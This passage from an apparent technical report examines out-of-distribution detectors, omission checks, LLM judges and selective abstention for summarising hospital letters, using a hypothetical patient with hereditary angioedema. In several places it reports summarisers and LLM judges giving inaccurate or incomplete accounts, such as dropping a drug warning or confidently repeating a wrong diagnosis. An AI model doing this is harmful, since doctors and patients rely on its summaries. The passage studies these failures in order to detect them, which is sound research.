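The binary classifier had the highest AUROC in most columns. It separated BBC articles from other inputs, but its scores for other newspapers' articles (near shifts) and chats between friends (far shifts) overlapped heavily. RMD's scores for other news mostly fell between those for BBC articles and those for conversations. This makes RMD more useful to a developer who wants to accept near shifts, since a model can often summarise an unfamiliar article well.

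### Legal texts and rare diseases

When Ren and colleagues tested their translation model on legal texts, every method failed to detect that the inputs were unfamiliar. The best AUROC was 0.511, where 0.5 is chance, and RMD applied to the input scored only 0.389. RMD scored 0.840 on medical texts and 0.957 on a translation of the Koran.

The legal texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data. Of the distinct words in the legal sample, 48.8% also occurred in the training sample, compared with 45.4% for held-out text from the training collection and 33.5% for medical texts. Newer detectors have not solved the problem. In 2026, Hofmann and colleagues tried a range of methods on the legal texts, and the best AUROC was 0.65.

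In that experiment, the detectors' failure to flag the legal texts did no harm, because the model translated them better than any other set. Arguably, the detectors were right and the label "out-of-distribution" was wrong. The result also shows that these scores respond to the kind of text, and that text on a specialised subject may not score high if its wording is familiar.

This is a serious limitation for letters like Mrs K.'s. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a summariser on its own letters. Mrs K.'s letter has the same layout and clinical English as the others, with a date, symptoms, treatments and instructions, so its embedding will probably be close to those of a thousand letters about allergic reactions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, the survey cited earlier, calls such cases in image recognition "fine-grained" and gives the example of telling apart medical conditions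 that look similar.

Averaging makes a rare detail even harder to detect. Suppose the letter has 200 tokens, of which eight are pieces of "icatibant". In the one-number example, suppose the ordinary tokens average 0 and each piece of "icatibant" has the very unusual value of 10. The average for the whole letter is 80/200 = 0.4, which gives an RMD of 0.16 − 0.75 = −0.59, so the letter looks slightly more familiar than the document at 0.5. The example exaggerates the problem a little, because attention would also change the embeddings of nearby words, but a single drug name can't shift the average of a long document very far.

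None of these experiments tested documents with ordinary form but rare content, so it is unknown how often a detector would miss them. Missing one would not strictly be an error, since a rare input still belongs to the training distribution. OOD detectors are better suited to detecting a different kind of document, such as a chat log pasted into a program for medical letters.

### Giving unusual tokens more weight

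Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD to address a problem with averaging token embeddings. They illustrate it with texts of two tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers. In the familiar texts, the tokens are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the unfamiliar ones, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No token in the unfamiliar texts is close to a familiar one, but both kinds of text average about (0, 0), so a method that uses only the average can't distinguish them.

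AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\bar{z} = \sum_{s} a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top} z_s)}{\sum_{s'}\exp(\beta\, w^{\top} z_{s'})}$$

*z_s* is the embedding of token *s*, *w* is a direction that the detector learns, and *β* controls how much more weight tokens get when they lie in that direction. When *β* is 0, all tokens count equally, which gives the plain average. The full detector learns many directions and adds up the document's differences from the training set along each one.

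In the "icatibant" example, with *w* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, each piece of the drug name gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together, the eight pieces have 86% of the weight instead of 4%, and the letter's average rises from 0.4 to 8.6. A real detector might not learn a direction that picks out rare drug names, because it learns its directions from familiar texts. Hofmann and colleagues also found it hard to trace a high score on a summary to particular tokens, so a doctor might get a warning without learning which word caused it.

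The improvement was large on the XSum model. The table shows results for methods that did not train on unfamiliar examples. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar documents that pass as familiar when the threshold lets through 95% of BBC articles.

| Method, applied to the document | CNN/Daily Mail AUROC | CNN/Daily Mail missed | Newsroom missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.690 | 92.2% | 64.0% |
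| Deep SVDD, an older learned detector | 0.758 | 74.2% | 36.1% |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 12.9% | 5.8% |

The share missed is easier to interpret than the AUROC. At this threshold, the detector with an AUROC of 0.69 missed more than nine in ten CNN/Daily Mail articles, though most readers would take that score to mean weak but usable. When the researchers also gave the methods 10,000 web documents as examples of unfamiliar text, AP-OOD missed 0.05% and the binary classifier 1.8%. Detecting another publisher's news is therefore nearly solved, at least for a model from 2020 with a known training set.

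Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unusual cases are rare. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 letters, of which 100 describe rare conditions, and assume generously that AP-OOD detects these as easily as it detects CNN/Daily Mail articles when it has been given no unfamiliar examples. It would catch 87 of them, but it would also flag 5% of the 9,900 ordinary letters, or 495. Staff would have to read 582 letters to find 87 unusual ones. That may be worth the effort, but only if they keep taking the warnings seriously when about six in seven are false.

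### Deleting the strange sentences

Krishna and colleagues, whose experiments with inserted code and web addresses were described earlier, calculated an RMD for each sentence to avoid averaging over the whole document. They fitted the two Gaussians to sentences instead of documents. They then deleted every sentence that scored above a threshold and summarised the rest.

The filter needed no examples of noise and no additional model. Its AUROC for detecting noise, averaged over the four datasets, ranged from 0.83 for emojis to 0.91 for random sentences and web addresses. Improbability was again an unreliable sign that text did not belong. Scoring each sentence by the average improbability of its tokens under GPT-2, an older language model, gave an AUROC of 0.55 for emojis and 0.62 for web addresses.

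The table shows ROUGE-1 scores when half of the text was noise.

| Dataset, model size and noise | Clean | Noisy | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, 50 million, code | 43.4 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
| XSum, 200 million, web addresses | 47.0 | 37.6 | 45.7 |
| SAMSum, 500 million, random sentences | 53.5 | 42.2 | 50.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, 500 million, code | 46.2 | 42.2 | 43.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, 50 million, code | 44.5 | 36.7 | 33.6 |

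The filter recovered more than half of the lost quality, averaged over model sizes, in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and noise. In the article about February's industrial figures, it replaced the empty "Here are some of the highlights" with a correct sentence about the fall in activity. But it made the summaries worse for two of the three model sizes on CNN/Daily Mail with code as the noise.

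A threshold of 0 removed useful sentences and sometimes lowered the quality of the summaries. A threshold of 500 did almost no harm but removed less noise. Of the six rules the researchers tried, the best set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores in clean documents. Deleting good text did more damage than leaving some noise in. When less than about 70% of the deleted text was noise, the summaries usually got worse, even if the filter had removed nearly all of the noise.

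With this threshold, the filter deletes about 1% of the sentences in clean documents. Mrs K.'s letter has nine sentences, so the filter would delete about 90 sentences from 1,000 clean letters of the same length. It deletes the sentences least like the hospital's usual ones, which could plausibly include "We gave icatibant 30 mg under the skin". It might well keep three lines of another patient's blood results, because they look like normal hospital text.

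Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can remove useful information, but say that it almost always does more good than harm on noisy documents, which is a fair reading of their results. Most hospital letters contain far less noise than these test documents, though, so filtering would help less and could still lose the same 1%. Losing one important sentence would hardly change the ROUGE score. For medical letters, it would be safer to highlight the flagged sentences for a reader than to delete them, because a false alarm would then take a few seconds to check instead of leaving a treatment out of the summary.

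### Detectors for large language models

The methods described so far require a sample of the training data and access to the model's embeddings. A hospital that prompts a general LLM usually has no such sample, and if the model is closed and commercial, it can't access the embeddings either. LLMs are also trained on broad data in several stages, as discussed earlier, so it is unclear what counts as unfamiliar.

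Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on one small decoder-only model, which has the same basic design as current LLMs. The model, Pythia-160M, has 160 million parameters and was trained on an open collection of text called the Pile. A decoder-only model predicts every token of the text it reads, so it can also provide the input's perplexity. The table gives the AUROCs for separating five kinds of text from the Pile.

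| Text | Perplexity of the input | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Articles related to long COVID | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Clinical records | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Posts from the forum 4chan | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Perplexity detected unfamiliar inputs better than the Mahalanobis distance on four of the five sets here, so it doesn't always fail as it did on BBC summaries. Long COVID was a new condition, but the result for it may not carry over to rare diseases. The comparison was with the whole Pile, which mixes many kinds of text, so the detectors may have responded only to the articles being medical. Comparing the long COVID articles with articles about familiar diseases would test this. Even AP-OOD missed 57% of the clinical records at the threshold that passes 95% of familiar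 texts.

Another approach uses a second language model in place of the missing data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, start from a result in statistics. The best possible score is the probability of a text among unfamiliar inputs divided by its probability among familiar ones. Nobody knows the probability among unfamiliar inputs, so they substitute a general pretrained model, *θ*. The same model after fine-tuning on the familiar kind of text, *θ′*, supplies the other probability:

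$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

If fine-tuning on legal documents made a text much more probable, the text is likely to be a legal document. Otherwise, the ratio is high and the text may be unfamiliar to the system.

They tested this with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, open models from 2023. The familiar texts were posts to online newsgroups. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of three other datasets. The probability of the text alone had an AUROC of 0.008 on one of them, a set of short film reviews, which means it almost always ranked the reviews as more familiar than the newsgroup posts. Length probably explains much of this. The probability of a text is a product with one factor per token, so a short review is far more probable than a long post, however strange it is. Dividing by a second model's probability largely removes the effect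 of length.

These were far shifts, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the easier case. An older method that measures distances in a much smaller model had already scored between 0.990 and 1.000 on the same three datasets. Near-perfect results therefore don't show that the ratio would detect an unusual letter among ordinary ones.

The ratio may lower the score of a rare medical case. Suppose the general model gives "icatibant" a probability of 1 in 100,000 at some point in a letter, and the model fine-tuned on hospital letters gives it 1 in 50,000. Both probabilities are very low, but the name halves the ratio because rare drugs are more common in hospital letters than elsewhere. Like RMD, the ratio indicates where a text probably comes from, and it discounts anything that is rare in all kinds of text.

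Short inputs contain too little text for the ratio to work well. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer a question first, then scored the question and answer together. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems calculated that 60% of the states have them and gave 30 as its final answer. The strange answer made the unfamiliar question easier to detect. Ren and colleagues similarly found that a summary can be a better guide than the document to whether the input is unfamiliar. Scoring the summary would help less if the model summarised an unusual letter as a fluent account of an allergic reaction.

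Newer proposals try to use less data. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes estimating the necessary statistics from an LLM's training data as impractical, and replaces the average training embedding with a mathematically derived quantity. The method is designed to detect hallucinations in reasoning, so it would need separate testing on unusual inputs. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* trains a small additional model on how the LLM's internal activity changes from layer to layer, and needs no unfamiliar examples or labels.

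*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) changes the LLM itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The paper makes the router probabilistic and tests whether the resulting uncertainty can be used to detect unfamiliar questions. It tests a small shift, from one set of school science questions to another, and a large shift, from school science to law or medicine. Both are changes of dataset, as in nearly all of this research, and neither resembles a rare case within a familiar type of document.

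All three proposals need access to the model's internals, and the likelihood ratio needs the probabilities that two related models give to the input. Someone who can only send a letter to a commercial service and receive a summary has neither. There appear to be very few published input detectors that work without them.

A hospital could still compare each new letter with its own archive, using the embeddings of a separate open model. This would measure how unusual the letter is for the hospital, which can differ from how unusual it is for the summariser, and a single rare drug name might have little effect on the embedding of a whole letter. For rare content, a much simpler check might work better. A program could flag every letter that mentions a drug or diagnosis found in fewer than, say, ten earlier letters. It would catch "icatibant" without access to the summariser, but it would also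 flag misspelt drug names.

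## Can a bad summary be caught, and when should the system decline?

Whether a letter is unusual doesn't determine whether its summary is good, so a hospital also needs to check the output. A new letter has no reference summary to compare with, so the check can use only the letter and the generated summary.

### Comparing claims with the source

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second. A program can give it Mrs K.'s letter with each sentence of the summary in turn. "She carries an adrenaline auto-injector" should get a low score, because nothing in the letter supports it.

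A question-answering check turns the summary into questions, such as "What does Mrs K. keep for emergencies?" A model then answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the letter. Here the answer from the summary would be "an adrenaline auto-injector" and the answer from the letter would be "two doses of icatibant", and the mismatch reveals the error.

Both checks start from what the summary contains, so neither would detect that the warning about ACE inhibitors is missing. The question-answering check can also run in reverse, with questions written from the letter. "Which blood-pressure drugs must Mrs K. avoid?" would have no answer in the bad summary. But every summary omits most of its source, so many of the unanswered questions would concern details that can safely be left out, and the check would need a way to identify the questions that matter.

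These checks are sometimes less accurate on unfamiliar text. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) tested several of them on short LLM-written hotel descriptions, which differ from the texts these checks are usually trained on. At least 19 people judged each of 120 descriptions, and the researchers compared each check's score with the share of people who saw an error. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

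| Check | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a newer entailment model | 0.67 |
| Share of words that also occur in the source | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| LaBSE, a comparison of embeddings | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa v3, an older entailment model | 0.08 |

Two entailment models can evidently differ widely on the same unfamiliar text. The embedding comparison did badly because a hotel description with an invented detail is still about the same hotel. Likewise, a summary that mistakes hereditary angioedema for an allergy is still about a swollen tongue. Counting shared words did surprisingly well, but like ROUGE, it can easily miss a negation.

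*LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 automatic scores across five domains and concluded that scores built to measure factual consistency work on news but fail to generalise to specialised domains. Its results are mixed, though, since the rank correlation between SummaC-CV, an entailment-based score, and human judgements was higher on scientific papers (0.70) than on news (0.65). A hospital would have to test any such check on its own letters, ideally scoring rare cases separately, which neither study did.

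### Language models as judges

A more flexible check is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare the summary with the source and report errors. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition in which Gemma 4 31B split each medical note into claims and checked them against the transcript. Across 21 entries, its faithfulness scores agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.91) with an automatic score based on matching keywords and medical terms. But a language model also wrote the reference notes used for the automatic score, so, as the paper acknowledges, some of the agreement could come from tendencies that language models share.

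Judges also differ in how readily they report errors. Schmidtová and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked far too many errors in the hotel descriptions, often for nonsensical reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini marked only genuine errors but missed many. The models marked more errors when asked to be more lenient.

The best evidence on omissions comes from a companion paper to the scribe audit described earlier, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work for an evaluation company, copied carefully verified notes, removing one fact from each of 293 copies and adding or altering one fact in each of another 202. A GPT-family judge then scored each original and its copy. A judge that can't tell them apart should give the flawed copy the lower score half the time, counting ties as half.

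Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed copy scored lower in 79–94% of pairs when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but in only 50–63% when they had removed one. In practice, a judge sees one note with nothing to compare it with, which is harder. The best version that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. A version that answered yes or no flagged 42% and 32%, respectively. Telling the judge to look for missing facts mostly made it rate all notes more harshly, including the complete ones.

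A Gemini-family judge did somewhat better, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and under 4% of complete ones, so the result depends on the model. It too was much better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions. The GPT-family judges did not use extended reasoning, to keep costs realistic.

Fox and colleagues argue that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Their remedy is to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. "Does the note record that adrenaline failed?" is a much easier question. They did this in two ways:

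| Method | Flagged, notes with an omission | Flagged, complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| A series of prompts, with a separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt covering the whole procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 154 of 1,000 notes contain an omission, the same rate as in the scribe audit. The separate checks would find 38 of them, miss 116 and raise 23 false alarms. The single prompt would find 57 and raise 52 false alarms. These figures may be optimistic, because none of the thresholds set on the test notes carried over to notes from commercial scribes. Both methods also failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere, though this is arguably a milder omission because a careful reader can still find the fact.

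If a rare fact such as "None of them helped" isn't on the list, nobody will look for it in the summary. When the researchers built their test, the extraction step recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human writers had listed. Deciding which facts matter was much harder. When two frontier models graded importance without guidance, their agreement was 0.18, barely above chance. With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.66, although the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of facts.

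### Learning importance from old summaries

Doctors have been deciding what belongs in a summary for decades, so their past choices are another source of information about importance. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used 5,000 hospital admissions to build a detector that works in three steps:

1. A small model, trained on doctors' earlier summaries, ranks every sentence in the patient's notes by how likely a doctor would be to include its content.
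2. An LLM checks whether the new summary covers each of the top 100 sentences.
3. The detector shows the reader the uncovered sentences, in order of rank.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the flags as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When GPT-5-mini ranked the sentences instead, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The clinicians may have agreed too readily, because they saw an LLM-written explanation beside each flag and the test included no deliberately false flags.

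The study couldn't measure how many omissions the detector missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. The top 100 sentences included only about half of those whose content appeared in doctors' summaries, partly because an average admission has more than 100 such sentences.

A detector trained this way could also repeat the problem it is meant to solve, because it learns what doctors usually include. That probably covers a failed treatment, but the detector might rank an older patient's wish to avoid residential care low because earlier summaries seldom mentioned such wishes.

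Lin and colleagues describe a related system, CARE, which uses LLM judges to score every sentence and sets its thresholds by a statistical method designed to control the error rate. Such methods generally control the average error rate over cases like those used to set the thresholds, so they can still do badly on a small group of cases.

### When every attempt agrees

Another kind of check needs no judgement about importance. A summariser that is guessing will often give different answers when it runs several times. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes two methods that use this. SelfCheckGPT generates several responses to the same prompt and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. Semantic entropy groups the responses by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread:

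$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

Here *p(c)* is the share of responses with meaning *c*. If five of ten summaries give Mrs K.'s diagnosis as an allergic reaction and five give it as hereditary angioedema, the entropy is 1 bit, which is a clear warning. If all ten wrongly give it as an allergic reaction, the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were right.

A pull towards common cases would tend to produce the same error every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well repeated errors and errors that vary between attempts can be detected, using short factual questions and four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy detected varying errors well (AUROC 0.82–0.92), but on errors that the model repeated in all 15 extra attempts, it did about as well as guessing or worse (AUROC 0.36–0.54). Larger models made fewer varying errors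 but about as many repeated ones.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found much the same with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, using sets of 50 answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of these sets, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall.

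These experiments used questions with one right answer, whereas summaries can differ harmlessly in what they include. This is an extra problem for rare details, because if only one summary in ten keeps the warning about ACE inhibitors, a check that compares it with the other nine may flag the warning as a possible hallucination. A better check would compare all ten summaries with the letter and look for facts that the letter supports and at least one summary includes, but that are missing from the one the doctor will see.

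Asking a different model should help if the two make different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Adding information from a second model's internal state also improved error detection. In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance. The two findings about shared errors are compatible because a small overlap can still exceed chance.

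A summariser and its judge are most likely to share errors where all developers' training data lean the same way, as they probably do in linking swollen tongues to allergies. A judge that also associates swollen tongues with allergies may accept the wrong diagnosis. Using the summariser as its own judge seems worse still, since Min and colleagues found systematic bias when models assessed their own summaries. Using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but its agreement with the summariser is not independent confirmation.

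### Choosing which summaries to show

A system can use any of these scores for selective generation, showing a summary only if its predicted quality is high enough. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2022 on their PEGASUS model, which they had fine-tuned on BBC articles. People rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets, and the researchers calculated how well each score ranked the summaries by quality.

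They used Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, a *τ* of 0 means half the pairs are in the right order, and a *τ* of 0.256 means 63% are.

| Score | BBC articles | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Entailment | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| OOD score of the summary (RMD) | 0.053 | 0.385 |
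| Perplexity and OOD scores combined | 0.235 | 0.422 |

On chat conversations, perplexity's correlation with summary quality fell to 0.068, so it was almost useless on the documents where a warning was most needed. Combining it with OOD scores, which measure how far a text's embedding is from the training data, gave the best ranking over all four datasets. On the BBC articles, however, the OOD score was almost no help in telling good summaries from bad ones. It helped elsewhere largely because it identified chats and Reddit posts, which this model summarised badly.

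A quality-against-abstention curve shows how declining affects summary quality. The horizontal axis is the share of summaries the system withholds, starting with those it predicts to be worst, and the vertical axis is the average quality of the rest. The curve is flat if the system withholds summaries at random and rises if its predicted quality scores are useful. An earlier rise means the scores are better at identifying the worst summaries.

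The ratings in the study allow a simple example. Suppose a program can't judge summaries at all but always recognises the type of document, and withholds one whole dataset after another. On a scale where 1 is the best rating, the curve would pass through these points:

| Withheld | Share withheld | Average rating of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.54 |
| Chats | 25% | 0.59 |
| Chats and Reddit posts | 50% | 0.66 |
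| Everything except BBC articles | 75% | 0.70 |

This curve rises steadily, even though the program never distinguishes a good summary from a bad one of the same type. The real system behaved somewhat similarly. It first withheld mostly chats and Reddit posts, and it kept nearly all the news until it had withheld about 30% overall. A good curve would therefore give little assurance that the system would catch a bad summary of Mrs K.'s letter, which looks like the hospital's other letters.

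The curve also leaves out what declining costs. If *p* is the probability that a summary is bad, *C* the harm a bad summary does and *c* the cost of not having one, the system should decline when

$$p\,C > c$$

If reading the original takes five minutes and a bad summary does as much harm as losing 500 minutes, the system should decline whenever the probability of a bad summary is above 1%. The harm depends on what the summary leaves out, so one threshold is unlikely to be right for every letter.

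### Who gets refused

Suppose a system declines to summarise 5% of 9,900 letters about common conditions and 40% of 100 letters about rare ones. The overall rate of 5.4% (535 of 10,000 letters) doesn't show that letters about rare conditions are eight times as likely to be declined. Patients with those conditions may then wait longer for someone to read their letters.

The division could be even sharper for speech. Judging by the dysarthria test described earlier, a scribe that accurately predicted its word error rate and declined above 25% would serve most people with mild dysarthria but almost nobody with severe dysarthria. Declining may still be better than writing a note from such an inaccurate transcript, but the patients it turned away would get no benefit from the scribe.

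Research on classifiers, which choose a label instead of writing text, supports the concern. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a classifier with a confidence threshold declines most often on the smallest subgroups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how, in lending, applicants from under-represented groups are more likely to get uncertain predictions. Lenders then send these applicants to manual review, which takes longer and depends more on the individual loan officer.

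Conversely, a system may be confident about the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a model summarises 100 letters about hereditary angioedema. It misreports the disease as an allergy in 50 summaries, with high confidence, and gets the other 50 right, with low confidence. If the system withholds the 50 low-confidence summaries, its accuracy on the disease falls from 50% to zero, even if its average accuracy across letters about all conditions improves.

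*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports milder versions of this in five image and text datasets, using models from that time. Average accuracy always rose as the classifiers declined more cases, but the least accurate group improved less than the others and sometimes got worse. In a task comparing pairs of sentences, declining half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell.

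One of their tasks was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube or other device, some of whom are still undiagnosed. Mrs K.'s letter presents the reverse problem, because it contains the usual treatment for an allergy without the allergy.

Later studies found that declining doesn't correct such differences by itself. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports that declining lowered the overall error rate without making outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), an income classifier that declined uncertain cases had false-negative rates that differed by up to 0.4 between groups. A rule that also declined predictions at high risk of unfairness reduced the gap to 0.2.

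Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained the model to do equally well on every group. Letting it decline cases then improved accuracy for each group. The method requires knowing the groups during training, which is difficult when a group is a few patients with a disease nobody thought to label. None of these studies involved summaries, so the size of the effect in summarisation is unknown.

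### Quoting, flagging and asking a person

A system with low confidence in its summary could quote the source passage beside each claim instead of withholding the summary. The doctor would then read "We gave icatibant 30 mg under the skin" next to the statement about treatment. A program can check that each quotation matches the letter exactly, without using a language model. This check would catch a wrong drug name in the quotation, but the system could still quote the wrong passage.

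Extraction, like quotation, doesn't solve the problem of choosing what matters. A summary that copies "None of them helped" loses the meaning unless it also includes the sentence before it, which lists the drugs. Copying only that earlier sentence would be worse, because readers might assume the allergy drugs had worked.

Flagging individual sentences is a less demanding task. OmitEHR takes 18–20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, and at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of its top ten flags as omissions. Reading ten sentences to find five or six useful ones seems a good use of a doctor's time. But a summary with no flags, or with flags only on common matters, may look safer than it is.

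The remaining option is to send the case to a person, but people miss errors too. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. The rates were similar for omissions and factual mistakes. If a physician catches 30% of omissions and the separate fact checks independently catch 24.6%, about 53% of omissions still get through (0.70 × 0.754).

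Less specialised reviewers can do worse. Schmidtová and colleagues recruited 124 people online to mark errors in hotel descriptions, and only 24% passed the attention checks, which contained obvious errors. Company experts later examined a sample of the marked errors and found that slightly more than half were not errors. This happened more often with longer source texts, apparently because people marked information as unsupported when they couldn't find it quickly.

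Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections and found that every one had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, most often a missing fact. If a system declines and passes the work to a person, an evaluation should therefore measure the person's error rate too.

What the person is asked to read also matters. A doctor who checks a fluent draft about an allergic reaction has little reason to suspect another disease, but the first sentence of Mrs K.'s letter says "hereditary angioedema". The letter has nine sentences, so reading it in full takes little time. For a hospital stay with 580 sentences of notes, flags linked to the source are a more realistic fallback.

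## What should an out-of-distribution test of a communication model include?

A hospital can't tell how well any of these safeguards works for patients like Mrs K. unless it tests them on such patients. An overall score can hide failures on rare cases. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians compared 104 AI-written summaries with the patients' records and found 97 of them (93%) accurate. The exceptions mainly involved complex cases with rare illnesses or a complicated order of events.

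A test needs enough unusual cases, scored separately, to show how much worse a system does on them. Many of these cases will be rare rather than strictly out-of-distribution (OOD), but the same design works for both.

### Readers and strata

Testers should first write down which documents the system will process, who will read the summaries and what they will use them for. A description such as "emergency department letters that family doctors use to decide on treatment" is specific enough for testers to know where to draw their sample and which details matter, whereas "hospital letters" is too vague.

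They can then divide the unusual documents into strata, groups that share a property and get their own scores. The four ways in which the letter could be unusual give four strata:

| Stratum | Version of the letter | What the reader must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rare content | As written | She must not take ACE inhibitors |
| Unusual wording | The same facts in a colleague's private shorthand | She must not take ACE inhibitors |
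| Foreign material | Another patient's blood results in the middle | Only her own results and treatment |
| Unfamiliar combination | No diagnosis and no icatibant | The allergy drugs did not work |

Ordinary letters form a fifth group, for comparison. A letter written in shorthand about a rare disease belongs to two groups, so testers should count such letters separately, or they won't know which property caused an error.

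Balde and colleagues selected the hardest tenth of their examples by counting fragmented words, and researchers test detectors on near and far datasets. Neither of these automatic ways to choose test inputs would reliably pick out a letter whose most important sentence is "None of them helped".

To test unusual wording, testers can use *FLUKE* (2025), which provides controlled changes to a text, from spelling to dialect and style. Language models write the changes and people check them. Their effect depended heavily on the task, so a model that copes with slang in one task may not cope with it in a summary. Testers also can't assume that a bigger model will be more stable, because *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its stability when the wording changed but the meaning didn't.

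### Pairs that differ in one detail

An out-of-distribution test should include pairs of inputs that are identical except for one detail, which is rare in one input and common in the other. Suppose a summariser drops the warning from 12% of letters about rare conditions. The warning's rarity might be the cause, but such letters may also be longer and more complicated. Testers can separate these explanations by giving the summariser the same letter twice, once with "Mrs K. must not take ACE inhibitors" and once with a far more common kind of warning, "Mrs K. must not take penicillin". If the summariser keeps the penicillin warning and drops the other, the letter's length and complexity can't be the reason.

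Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, built pairs with unusual care. They wanted to know whether a doubtful diagnosis in an AI-written note spreads to later summaries, and they used the records of 300 hospital admissions:

1. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reworded a passage in the notes without changing its meaning.
2. It then added to the reworded passage a diagnosis that the record didn't contain, phrased as an unconfirmed possibility.
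3. A second model, Gemma 4 26B, summarised both versions.
4. An evaluating model labelled the diagnosis in each summary as confirmed, possible or absent.

Both versions contained the reworded passage, so they differed only in the added diagnosis. The researchers counted the diagnosis as carried over if it appeared in the summary of the version that included it but not in the summary of the other version.

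This happened in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. A bias towards typical content would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap was not statistically significant. Whole-summary scores showed no detectable change, so they would not help find this kind of error.

A good summariser would arguably leave out the added diagnosis in that experiment, but it should keep the added detail in a test of rare warnings. The pairs work in the same way in both tests.

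An edit can spoil a pair by changing too much or by giving away the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to make the smallest realistic change to a medical question that would change its answer. It rejected edits as too dramatic if they altered several details at once, and as circular if they merely asserted the new answer. Changing Mrs K.'s disease, treatment and outcome together would be too dramatic. Adding "this was not an allergy" would be circular if the test is whether a doctor can infer this from the failure of adrenaline.

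### What can someone learn from the summary alone?

A communication model succeeds if a receiver who sees only its output can recover the details that matter and act on them. To test this, some doctors could read a summary of Mrs K.'s letter while others read the letter itself. Each doctor would choose a drug for her high blood pressure before answering the question "Which drugs must she avoid?", because asking the question first would alert them that she must avoid some drugs.

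The test also needs a group of doctors who read the full letter, because some of them will miss the warning too. If 95 of 100 doctors avoid ACE inhibitors after reading the letter and 70 of 100 do after reading the summary, the summary lowers the share who avoid the drugs by 25 percentage points.

A doctor who guesses that every swollen tongue is an allergy will usually be right. Pairing each allergy case with a version that isn't an allergy helps here too, because that doctor will get 50% of the single cases right but never both members of a pair. Testers should therefore give credit only when receivers get both versions right. Different doctors should read the two versions, so that nobody remembers the first one, which means comparing groups of doctors with similar experience.

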